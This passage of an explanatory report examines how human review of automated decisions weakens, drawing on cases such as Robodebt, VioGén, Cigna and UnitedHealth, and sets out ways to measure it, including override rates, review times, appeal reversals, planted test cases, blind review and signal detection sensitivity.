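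The managers' fear points to a cause that would apply in many offices. Nobody has to explain why they accepted a recommendation, but an override creates a record that senior staff can question. A manager who wants to avoid those questions therefore has a reason to prefer fewer overrides, even if he has no opinion about the algorithm. Advisers who see a colleague criticised for an override will probably make fewer themselves, and new staff will learn from them to do the same.

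An outsider could not have learned any of this from the formal rules, which gave advisers the authority to correct the system. They would have had to ask the advisers what happened when they used it. A low override rate would not have been conclusive either, because it could mean that the categories were mostly right or that managers had told people not to change them.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, oversight weakened mainly because targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy. Staff at Centrelink, the country's social security agency, were supposed to validate the notices, but investigations later found that many let them through without proper review.

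The EDPS judged that Centrelink's staff, unlike the Polish advisers, already understood enough to override the system, so more training would have done little good. An employee who suspected a debt was wrong still had to choose between investigating it and meeting the target.

Targets like these can also become harder to meet over time. If a claims office sets a target of 100 cases a day and its reviewers reach it by skimming, the manager sees that 100 is achievable and may raise the target to 120, which cuts the time per case from 4.2 minutes to 3.5. The reviewers who skim will still meet the target, but the one who reads files in full will seem to be underperforming, and she may leave or start skimming too.

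Robodebt is evidence that volume targets can make a formally required review ineffective. It is weaker evidence that review declined over time, since staff may have processed notices without proper review from the beginning. The same is true of the Polish job centres. The EDPS does not compare the early months of either system with the later ones.

### British recruitment dashboards

The ICO found a less obvious failure when it examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools. These tools analyse applications or skills tests and score how well each candidate fits the job. Most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported their decisions. Hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who advanced.

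The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring job candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject the candidates.

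The managers in this case may never have received a bad instruction. They had more applications than they could read and a dashboard that showed them where to begin. Starting with the strongest candidates is a reasonable way to fill a job, but the candidates with the most to lose from a wrong score then get the least attention, however carefully the managers review the green ones.

Some employers no longer involve a person in rejecting job applicants. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they had fully automated rejections.

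The dashboard also hides evidence that might change managers' minds. A manager who interviews green candidates will find that some are unsuitable, and may learn to be wary of high scores. She will almost never find out that a red candidate would have been excellent, because she didn't interview that person and probably didn't read the application. If the tool gives low scores to people who write in short sentences, she could use it for years, hire good staff every time and see no reason to read the red applications.

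## Which signs in everyday records show that oversight is weakening?

The hiring manager who barely looks at the red applications probably leaves a record, since recruitment software can log which applications she opened and when she rejected them. The claims office has similar logs, which a manager can search for signs of weakening oversight. The logs don't show which errors reviewers missed, because an accepted recommendation looks the same there whether it was right or wrong.

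The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, measure how many errors reviewers detect and how quickly they react, and document how often reviewers agree with each other. It gives no thresholds at which a manager should start to worry.

### What the override rate is made of

The override rate combines the wrong outputs that reviewers correct with the correct ones that they wrongly change:

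override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false override rate

For the day in the earlier table, the override rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.9%. The office can read this rate from its logs but does not know any of the three rates that produce it.

Suppose the office splits its ten reviewers into two teams. Over two days, each team reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and makes 50 overrides.

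| | Team A | Team B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 10 of 950 | 40 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Both teams override 5% of the AI's decisions, but claimants would be better off if Team B stopped reviewing. A manager could discover this by having someone recheck the overrides. About 40 of Team A's would prove right, compared with only about 10 of Team B's.

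The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. Each override corrects at most one error, so the share of errors that reviewers catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly has design faults and should not be deployed until its makers have fixed them.

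### When the override rate falls

Suppose the whole office starts out reviewing as well as Team A does and overrides the AI 50 times a day. A year later, it overrides the AI 26 times a day. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may be missing more of its errors.

| One day, 1,000 outputs | Before | Better AI | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 16 (32%) |
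| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides | 50 | 26 | 26 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 14 | 44 |

Rechecking the overrides would not help this time, because 16 of the 26 are right either way. The difference is in the 974 recommendations that reviewers accepted, of which four are wrong with a better AI and 34 with weaker review. If the office picked 200 of these accepted cases at random and had someone decide them again, preferably without seeing the AI's output or the first decision, it would find about one error with a better AI and about seven with weaker review.

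The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. An office that audits only overrides or complaints misses most of the accepted recommendations.

The supplier's list of updates can also help explain the fall. If the fall began in the week of a new version, the AI may well have improved. A slow fall between updates is harder to explain that way, although the claims may have become simpler.

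### The 95% agreement rate in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man reported for attacking his current or former partner will attack her again. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present. The system weights and adds up the answers, then assigns one of five risk levels from negligible to extreme. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women at the lowest levels from time to time, while women at the highest levels get an alarm button.

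Officers can raise the risk level that VioGén assigns, but they keep it in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which was done without access to the system's code or data, concludes that officers are delegating their judgment to the system. The audit takes the 95% figure from a 2014 study. Officials gave about the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation published in The Star.

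The conclusion may be right, but the agreement rate doesn't establish it. The rate would be 95% if 5% of the levels were too low and officers raised all of them, but also if 20% were too low and officers raised only a quarter of them. Officers also can't lower a level, so the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the system had overestimated the risk.

The women's later experiences give more reason for concern. Spain's Interior Ministry says about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. These are serious failures of protection, but some may have involved dangers that no officer could have seen in the file. The two lowest risk levels also contained 87% to 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021, so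 many victims would probably come from those levels even if the system ranked cases well.

What counts as a wrong risk level is also not always clear. VioGén's developers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protecting women. An office using levels set this way needs to decide what counts as an error before it can estimate an error rate.

### Review time

A log of review times can show that a proper review was impossible. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal records showing that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX flagged tests and procedures that were not on Cigna's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening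 patients' files.

One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At the claims office's rate of 4.2 minutes per claim, it would take nearly 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, but did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. If the former employees are right about the records, no doctor read these files. But the records don't show that oversight weakened, because Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade earlier and, by this account, had designed it so that doctors wouldn't need to read the files.

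In most offices, the signs of weakening oversight are subtle, and averages can hide them. Suppose one reviewer reads 35 of 100 files in full and skims the rest, averaging 4.15 minutes per case, while another spends 4.15 minutes on every case. Their averages are identical, but the first reviewer decides 65% of cases in about a minute or less and the second decides none that quickly. The office should therefore track that share as well as the average.

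Review time can fall for good reasons, such as a new screen that shows the payslip beside the recommendation, and it can rise because a reviewer left a case open over lunch. Targets also affect recorded review times. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group, describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes as the handling time for a prior authorization, which is an insurer's advance approval of treatment. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do these cases well in that time. When managers publish such a figure, staff have a reason to finish near it, however long a case needs.

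### Files opened before deciding

Some errors show up only in the payslips. Unless a reviewer is good at choosing suspicious payslips to open, the share of these errors she can catch is at most about the share of payslips she opens.

The log has to record the order of events, because a reviewer who clicks "refuse" and then opens the payslip to copy a figure into the notice didn't use the payslip to decide. The office should also count recommendations to refuse separately from recommendations to pay. In the British recruitment case, a manager who opened every green application and no red ones could have had a respectable overall rate of opening applications.

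This sign is easy to fake. If the office sets a target for opened files, reviewers can meet it with one extra click per case. The sign also stops working if the office moves the payslip onto the main screen. Reviewers then have nothing to open, though they may be checking more than before.

### Comparing reviewers, and comparing hours

If the office assigns claims at random, each reviewer gets about the same share of wrong outputs, so large and lasting differences in override rates come from the reviewers rather than the AI. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and over several months one reviewer overrides 2% and another 9%. The first catches at most 40% of the errors, and the second wrongly changes at least four correct outputs in every 100. Someone who checks only their average override rate, 5.5%, could miss both problems because it looks normal.

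Small differences in override counts mean little because they often arise by chance. A reviewer with 2,000 cases a month and an underlying override rate of 4.9% would make 98 overrides in an average month, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 79 to 117. On about one day in 150, she would make none. In a team of ten such reviewers, someone would have a day without overrides about every three weeks, and a manager who reprimanded that reviewer would be reacting to chance variation.

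Comparing reviewers is also misleading if they specialise. Someone who handles claims from self-employed people may override the AI more often because it handles irregular income poorly. When reviewers' override rates become more alike, the cause may be better training, or all of them may now be accepting nearly everything.

The same reasoning applies to times of day. A long queue doesn't make the AI more accurate, so a higher agreement rate in busy hours suggests that reviewers are checking less. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic scores when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures for the change.

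Suppose the claims reviewers override 5.4% of recommendations in quiet hours and 3.9% in busy ones. If the AI's error rate is 5% and the false override rate is 2% in both periods, their catch rate would be 70% in quiet hours and 40% in busy ones. But if the false override rate fell to 0.5% in busy hours, because hurried reviewers didn't bother with doubtful changes, the catch rate in those hours would still be about 69%. The office should also check that quiet and busy hours bring the same kinds of claims, and that reviewers aren't saving the difficult ones for later.

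### Copied reasons and fewer escalations

In *Human review*, the ICO, the British regulator, expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. A manager can search the log for repeated text. If a reviewer writes "evidence considered, decision amended" 40 times a month, the log doesn't show that she considered any evidence. But if she writes "holiday payment counted as regular wages" 40 times, that could be the most useful entry in the log, because a system with one fault will make the same mistake repeatedly.

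A written reason is better evidence of human review if it includes a fact from the claimant's file that was missing from the AI's output, such as the date of a holiday payment. Varied wording is weak evidence, since a language model can produce 40 versions of the same empty sentence. A specific reason can still be a bad one. Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, and upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test.

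Reviewers who are unsure of a case may pass it to a supervisor. The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for these escalations, including a way to settle disagreements between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. A drop in escalations can mean reviewers now know the rules better. It can also mean they no longer notice difficult cases, or that they avoid escalating because supervisors take a week to answer and the open case counts against the reviewer's target.

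Supervisors' decisions on escalated cases help to explain why reviewers are escalating less. Suppose reviewers used to escalate 60 cases a month, and supervisors changed the AI's recommendation in 15 of them. Reviewers now escalate 20. If supervisors still change about 15, reviewers have probably just stopped asking unnecessary questions. If supervisors change only five, reviewers may be accepting wrong recommendations they would once have queried, unless the AI has improved.

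### Reversals on appeal

A successful appeal is more direct evidence of an error than a short review time, because somebody has looked at the case again and changed the result. However, the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the office refused.

American health insurance shows how large the resulting uncertainty can be. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to nursing facilities that provide short-term care after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

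Out of every 1,000 denials, therefore, patients or providers appealed 180 and the insurers reversed 171. Nobody tested the other 820. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if the other 820 were all correct, to about 99%, if they were all incorrect. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the 95% reversal rate among appeals is higher than the error rate among the rest. But some patients with strong cases may have been too ill to appeal.

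An insurer that reverses a denial may not be admitting an error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse the denial before the case goes to an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating.

Reversal rates were much lower for other kinds of care. Patients appealed 36% of denials for long-term care hospitals, and insurers reversed 36% of those they appealed. For inpatient rehabilitation, patients appealed 31% of denials and insurers reversed 43% of those. Perhaps more people with weak cases appealed, but these stays also cost more, which gives insurers a stronger reason to stand by a denial. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that reversal rates for rehabilitation ranged from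 14% to 86% between insurers, so an average is a poor guide to any one insurer.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the largest insurers, also centres on a disputed reversal rate. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of patient Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth wrongly denied care to elderly people with an AI model that it knew had a "90% error rate", and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

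If both figures were right and applied to the same denials, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 denials that nobody appealed might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Either way, 90% would not be the AI's error rate, because that would also have to include the cases in which the model's output favoured the patient.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the model, nH Predict, to decide coverage. If so, the reversals don't measure the model's accuracy. The inspector general's figures cover denials in general, so they can't settle the dispute. They show that insurers reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the model.

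The case is still undecided. The court dismissed most of the claims but in February 2025 allowed claims for breach of contract to continue. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents on its use of AI, as ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports. UnitedHealth denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and said the court had not certified a class, meaning the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of everyone affected.

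HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate, it is more direct evidence about oversight than the 90% figure, because staff under such a target would agree with the algorithm almost all the time, whether or not it was right.

The share of appealed decisions that are reversed can rise because claimants spot more errors, even if reviewers make no more of them. Suppose a claims office refuses 300 claims a day, 20 of them wrongly. Four of those 20 claimants appeal, along with 16 whom the office rightly refused. If the appeal body always decides correctly, it reverses four of 20 decisions, or 20%. The office then adds the income figure it used to every notice. Reviewers still wrongly refuse 20 claims a day, but now 12 of those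 claimants spot the mistake and appeal, along with 12 who were rightly refused, and the reversal rate rises to 50%.

An office should therefore record how many people appeal as well as how many win. It should also assign each reversal to the month of the original decision, since appeals take time. Van Terheyden won his appeal seven months after his blood test. A second Cigna doctor had upheld the denial before an outside reviewer reversed it, so an office that tracked only internal appeals would have counted the denial as correct.

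### Five signs to track each month

The claims office could track five signs for each team.

| Sign | How to count it | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides as a share of all recommendations, with the AI version noted | It moves up or down without a new version |
| Quick decisions | Share of cases decided in about a minute or less | It rises |
| Evidence opened | Share of recommended refusals where the reviewer opened the payslips before deciding | It falls |
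| Busy-hour gap | Override rate in quiet hours minus the rate in busy hours | It widens |
| Reversals | Successful appeals per 100 refusals, by month of decision, next to the appeal rate | They rise while the appeal rate stays level |

Copied reasons, escalations and differences between individual reviewers need more interpretation, so they are more useful for investigating a change in one of these five than as monthly figures.

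The ICO expects organisations to document which error rates they will tolerate, but it doesn't set alert levels for signs like these. Organisations can derive their own from a baseline, such as the first 12 months. Suppose one team's override rate averages 4.9% over that year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a month from the average) of 0.4 percentage points. If the alert levels are two standard deviations from the average, a monthly rate below 4.1% or above 5.7% would trigger an alert.

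If the monthly figures vary in the usual bell-shaped way, about one in 20 will cross that line by chance. Tracking five signs for two teams produces ten figures a month, so the office should expect a false alarm roughly every other month. It could respond to a single crossing by asking the team what has changed. Two crossings in a row, or one beyond three standard deviations, would be a reason to recheck a sample of accepted recommendations.

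The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose the override rate falls by 0.1 points every month. A manager who compares each month with the average of the previous 12 will never see a gap of more than 0.65 points, which is too small to trigger an alert. Measured against the original average of 4.9%, the drop triggers an alert in the ninth month. When the supplier releases a new version of the AI, the office needs a new baseline for the override rate. It can keep the old baselines for how often reviewers decide quickly and how often they open the evidence, because a payslip still takes as long to read.

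A baseline describes what was normal, which may not have been good. If reviewers were already skimming most files in the first year, the office will get an alert only when they skim even more. During the baseline period, the office therefore needs to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, by planting errors in the queue or by having other staff decide some of the same claims blind.

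## How can an organisation test whether reviewers notice wrong outputs?

To measure its catch rate, the claims office needs cases where it knows, or can later establish, that the AI was wrong. Three tests can supply such cases.

| Test | What it measures that the logs can't |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | The share of known wrong outputs that reviewers correct in ordinary work |
| Blind review of a random sample | How many wrong outputs reviewers accepted, and of which kinds |
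| Decisions with the AI's output hidden | Whether reviewers can still decide alone, and how much the output sways them |

An auditor might ask the office to complete a checklist, for instance to confirm that it has warned reviewers about automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, argue that checklists are efficient but may assume that oversight works without establishing it. The alternative is to test whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and correctly override them, which costs more and takes some skill in running experiments. An office can run a small test of this kind in its own queue.

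### Planting errors in the queue

A planted error is a case with an AI output known to be wrong, which the office puts into the queue to see whether the reviewer notices. The system's own past failures make the best planted errors. If the woman with the holiday payment won her appeal, the office can copy her claim, change the name, employer, dates and amounts, and keep the mistake. Two experienced colleagues should confirm that the recommendation is still wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show it. The office gives the case an ordinary reference number and releases it at a random time to a random reviewer.

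The planted errors should cover every kind of mistake the office knows about. In the letter searches by Becker and colleagues, people became no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. An office that plants only errors involving holiday payments would therefore measure, and perhaps train, attention to those errors alone. The office should also plant errors in the claimant's favour, such as a recommendation to pay someone whose second job the system overlooked.

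A planted decision must never reach a real person. The EDPS checklist (May 2026) recommends introducing anomalies regularly, but only where this neither harms reviewers' performance nor affects individuals. Even if the claimant is invented, the software could still print a letter, pay into a real bank account or pass the reviewer's decision to the supplier as training data. The office should mark each planted case in a field that reviewers can't see, set the payment and letter systems to reject anything with that mark, and check that this works before the test begins. Changing the recommendation on a real claim would be more realistic, but a reviewer who missed the error would wrongly refuse a real claimant, so the office would have to hold back every such decision until someone had corrected it.

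The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when, and should later tell them which ones they missed. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a search for the underlying cause, not to scapegoating. If seven of the ten reviewers miss the same kind of holiday payment, the screen or the training is a more likely cause than carelessness.

### What airports have learned

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planting test items among real ones to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Its best-known use today is Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.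 Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must have more training.

The most thorough evaluation is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers compared screeners' performance on these with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted cases can distinguish stronger from weaker reviewers, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

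The planted threats were easier to find than the real items, of which screeners found 79%. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of planted threats would find 90% of real ones. A claims office should be equally cautious about the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, particularly if it builds its test cases from errors that somebody noticed, because errors that nobody has noticed are probably harder to find.

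Some planted threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of them and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws may start looking for those instead of weapons. In a claims office, a payslip in the wrong typeface or a claimant with no earlier correspondence could reveal that a case is a test.

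Old cases can also become too familiar. The airport's screeners found a growing share of the planted threats over the four years, perhaps because they had improved or had seen the images before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between people.

Immediate feedback also has a drawback. Screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. Likewise, a claims reviewer who overrides a suspected error and sees no message saying it was a test might begin to doubt the override, even if it was correct. The office can avoid this by giving feedback at the end of the day.

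Planted cases are time-stamped, so they can also show when attention drops. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners with a high workload began to find fewer threats after ten minutes, and the decline accelerated as the shift went on.

### How many planted errors are enough?

If the office plants 60 errors over three months and reviewers catch 45, the catch rate is 75%. That rate depends partly on chance, such as which reviewer gets which case and on what sort of day. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests, runs from about 63% to 84%. If reviewers caught 39 of 60 in the next three months, the rate would fall to 65%, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

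The office needs about 80 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share that reviewers catch. The risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed is 5%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 planted errors in each period. An office that plants 80 a quarter can therefore detect the larger fall by comparing consecutive quarters and the smaller one by comparing whole years. Reviewing 80 cases at 4.2 minutes each takes less than six hours, so most of the work is preparing them.

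These numbers are too small to judge individual reviewers. With 60 planted errors and ten reviewers, each reviewer sees six. A reviewer who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Airports have far more data and still struggle to score individual screeners reliably. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups, and at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person. On average across the four years, reaching 0.7 took 125 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.8 took 214. At 80 planted errors a quarter, each claims reviewer would see 32 a year and would need nearly seven years to reach 214. These numbers may not carry over exactly to benefit files, but the office should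 keep planted-error results out of bonus decisions and disciplinary cases and report them for the whole team.

### Does the test make reviewers more alert?

Planting errors to test reviewers could improve the performance being measured, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people found 68% of the ordinary targets in normal blocks of trials and 76% in blocks with extra targets.

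Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had members of the public search images for simulated tumours under two procedures. In one, two people checked each image. In the other, one person checked each image but also received many extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the extra images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. This kind of alertness is less useful, because people had apparently become more willing to report a tumour without becoming better at recognising one.

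A claims office would plant errors at a far lower rate. In a quarter, its reviewers see about 55,000 recommendations, of which 2,750 are wrong. Planting another 80 errors would raise the error rate from 5% to about 5.1%, which nobody would notice. Knowing about the test could still make reviewers more careful, and the planted errors would matter more if the AI improved. If the AI made only one error a day, reviewers would see more planted errors than real ones.

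The office can deal with most of this by planting errors at a low, steady rate all year. If this makes reviewers more alert, claimants benefit every day, and the measured catch rate reflects how the office normally works. A burst of planted errors in one week would measure reviewers when they are most alert, and Chen and Howe note that the effect of such bursts fades within a few dozen cases. The office can also check whether the override rate on real claims rises when planting begins. If it does, the catch rate was probably lower before the test than during it.

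### Blind review of a random sample

Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant. Blind review, in which a second person decides the same case without seeing the AI's output or the first decision, can find others. The EDPS describes this as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle" and says it keeps the first judgment from biasing the second.

The office draws accepted recommendations at random. For each one, it removes the recommendation, the extracted figures, any highlighting and the first reviewer's notes, then gives the original documents to a second reviewer with the full ten minutes to read them. The second reviewer makes mistakes too, so if the two decisions differ, a third person works out which is right without knowing which reviewer made which decision.

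Even then, the office will miss some errors. Chen and Howe cite research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. Two reviewers who both think that holiday pay counts as regular income will agree on the wrong answer. The office could send some of the cases on which reviewers agree to a specialist from outside the team.

Blind review needs a larger sample than planting because wrong outputs are rare among accepted ones. On the invented day in the claims office, reviewers accept 951 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A sample of 200 would contain about four wrong ones, from which the office could conclude only that reviewers miss between 7 and 48 errors a day. A sample of 1,000, drawn over a longer period, would contain about 21 and narrow the range to between 13 and 30, but reviewing it would take 10,000 minutes, or 24 working days for one reviewer.

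The office can make a second estimate of the catch rate by combining blind review with a recheck of overrides. If the recheck shows that reviewers correct 30 errors a day, and blind review shows that they miss between 13 and 30, they catch between about 50% and 70% of errors. If they catch a much higher share of the planted errors, the planted errors are probably too easy. American aviation officials planned a similar check of TIP. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on fictional threats with those on real ones.

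### Drawing the sample

The sample has to include favourable decisions, since errors in them rarely lead to complaints. It should also include enough refusals to measure errors among them. About 300 of the office's 1,000 daily recommendations are refusals, so a purely random sample of 200 would contain only about 60.

One solution is to sample refusals and payments separately and weight the results by each group's share of the queue. Suppose blind reviewers examine 500 accepted refusals and 500 accepted payments, and find 20 wrong refusals (4%) and six wrong payments (1.2%). Combining the samples without weighting gives 26 errors in 1,000 cases, or 2.6%, which is too high because refusals make up half the sample but only 30% of the queue. The weighted estimate is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1.2%, or about 2%.

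The same method works for other groups the office wants to examine closely, such as self-employed claimants or recommendations with low confidence scores. A computer should draw the cases, because a manager who picks them by hand may avoid the embarrassing ones. Reviewers shouldn't know in advance which decisions it will draw. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and target accuracy.

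An organisation needs a separate sample of overrides. Rechecking 200 of them blind would show fairly precisely what share were mistakes. Planting correct recommendations to see whether reviewers wrongly change them would be much less efficient, because if reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations, they would change only one or two out of 80.

### Decisions with the AI's output hidden

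When a reviewer misses a planted error, the test doesn't show why. She may have forgotten how to calculate an income, or she may know how but have trusted the recommendation. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system. Mitchell and colleagues expect long use of AI to wear down the skills that oversight depends on, which is a reason to repeat such tests.

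An organisation can give a reviewer a claim without the AI's recommendation or extracted figures and have her decide it from the documents. It records her answer, then shows her the AI's output and lets her change her mind. Comparing her first answer with the correct one shows whether she can decide claims without the AI, and comparing her two answers shows how much the AI sways her.

| Alone | After seeing a wrong output | In ordinary work | Likely problem |
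|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Misses the error | Knowledge of the rules |
| Right | Switches to wrong | Misses the error | Too much trust in the AI |
| Right | Stays right | Misses the error | Time or attention |

A single case proves little about a reviewer, so the office should look for patterns over many cases. The result in the last row is likely to be common where reviewers skim most files, because the test gives them ten minutes and ordinary work doesn't. The test therefore measures what reviewers can do rather than what they usually do. The office has to reduce reviewers' quotas to allow for the time the test takes, or they will skim the test as well.

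A fairer comparison is to give each reviewer 16 past cases that the AI got wrong, with its recommendation visible in eight and hidden in the other eight, chosen at random by a computer. Ten reviewers would provide 80 cases in each condition. If they get 80% right without the recommendation and 60% right with it, seeing the recommendation lowers their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. More training in the income rules wouldn't recover much of that loss.

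### Are reviewers better at finding errors, or just quicker to override?

A rising catch rate can mean that reviewers have become better at recognising wrong outputs, or that they now override more outputs, right and wrong alike. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate these two explanations. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias, also called the criterion, is how readily the person reports an error given some evidence of one.

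Imagine that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. Plotted on a graph, her suspicion of correct outputs forms one bell curve and her suspicion of wrong outputs forms another, further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which she overrides. The office can calculate sensitivity from two rates:

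d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can calculate. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A reviewer who overrides at random has a d′ of 0.

Team A caught 80% of wrong outputs and spoiled about 1% of correct ones, so its sensitivity is 0.842 + 2.307, or about 3.1. Team B had the same override rate but caught 20% of wrong outputs and spoiled about 4% of correct ones, so its sensitivity is −0.842 + 1.727, or about 0.9.

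The whole office, with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%, has a sensitivity of about 2.3. Suppose a manager urges reviewers to be more suspicious, and the catch rate rises to 80%. If they have only lowered their criterion and are no better at recognising errors, the false override rate rises to about 7%. They now miss 10 wrong outputs a day instead of 20, but wrongly override 68 correct ones instead of 19. The office makes 78 wrong decisions a day, twice as many as before and more than the AI would make alone. A manager who looked only at the planted errors would see the higher catch rate but not the extra false overrides, and would think the campaign had succeeded.

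TIP has this weakness. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the system couldn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. The claims office can avoid the problem by reporting the catch rate for planted errors alongside the false override rate from its blind recheck of overrides.

The criterion can also shift without an instruction. People searching for rare targets also raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review. An improved AI could therefore lower the catch rate by making errors rarer, even if sensitivity stays the same. The calculation assumes that both bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of benefit files. It is therefore more useful for comparing teams or periods than as an exact score.

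### Cases with no agreed right answer

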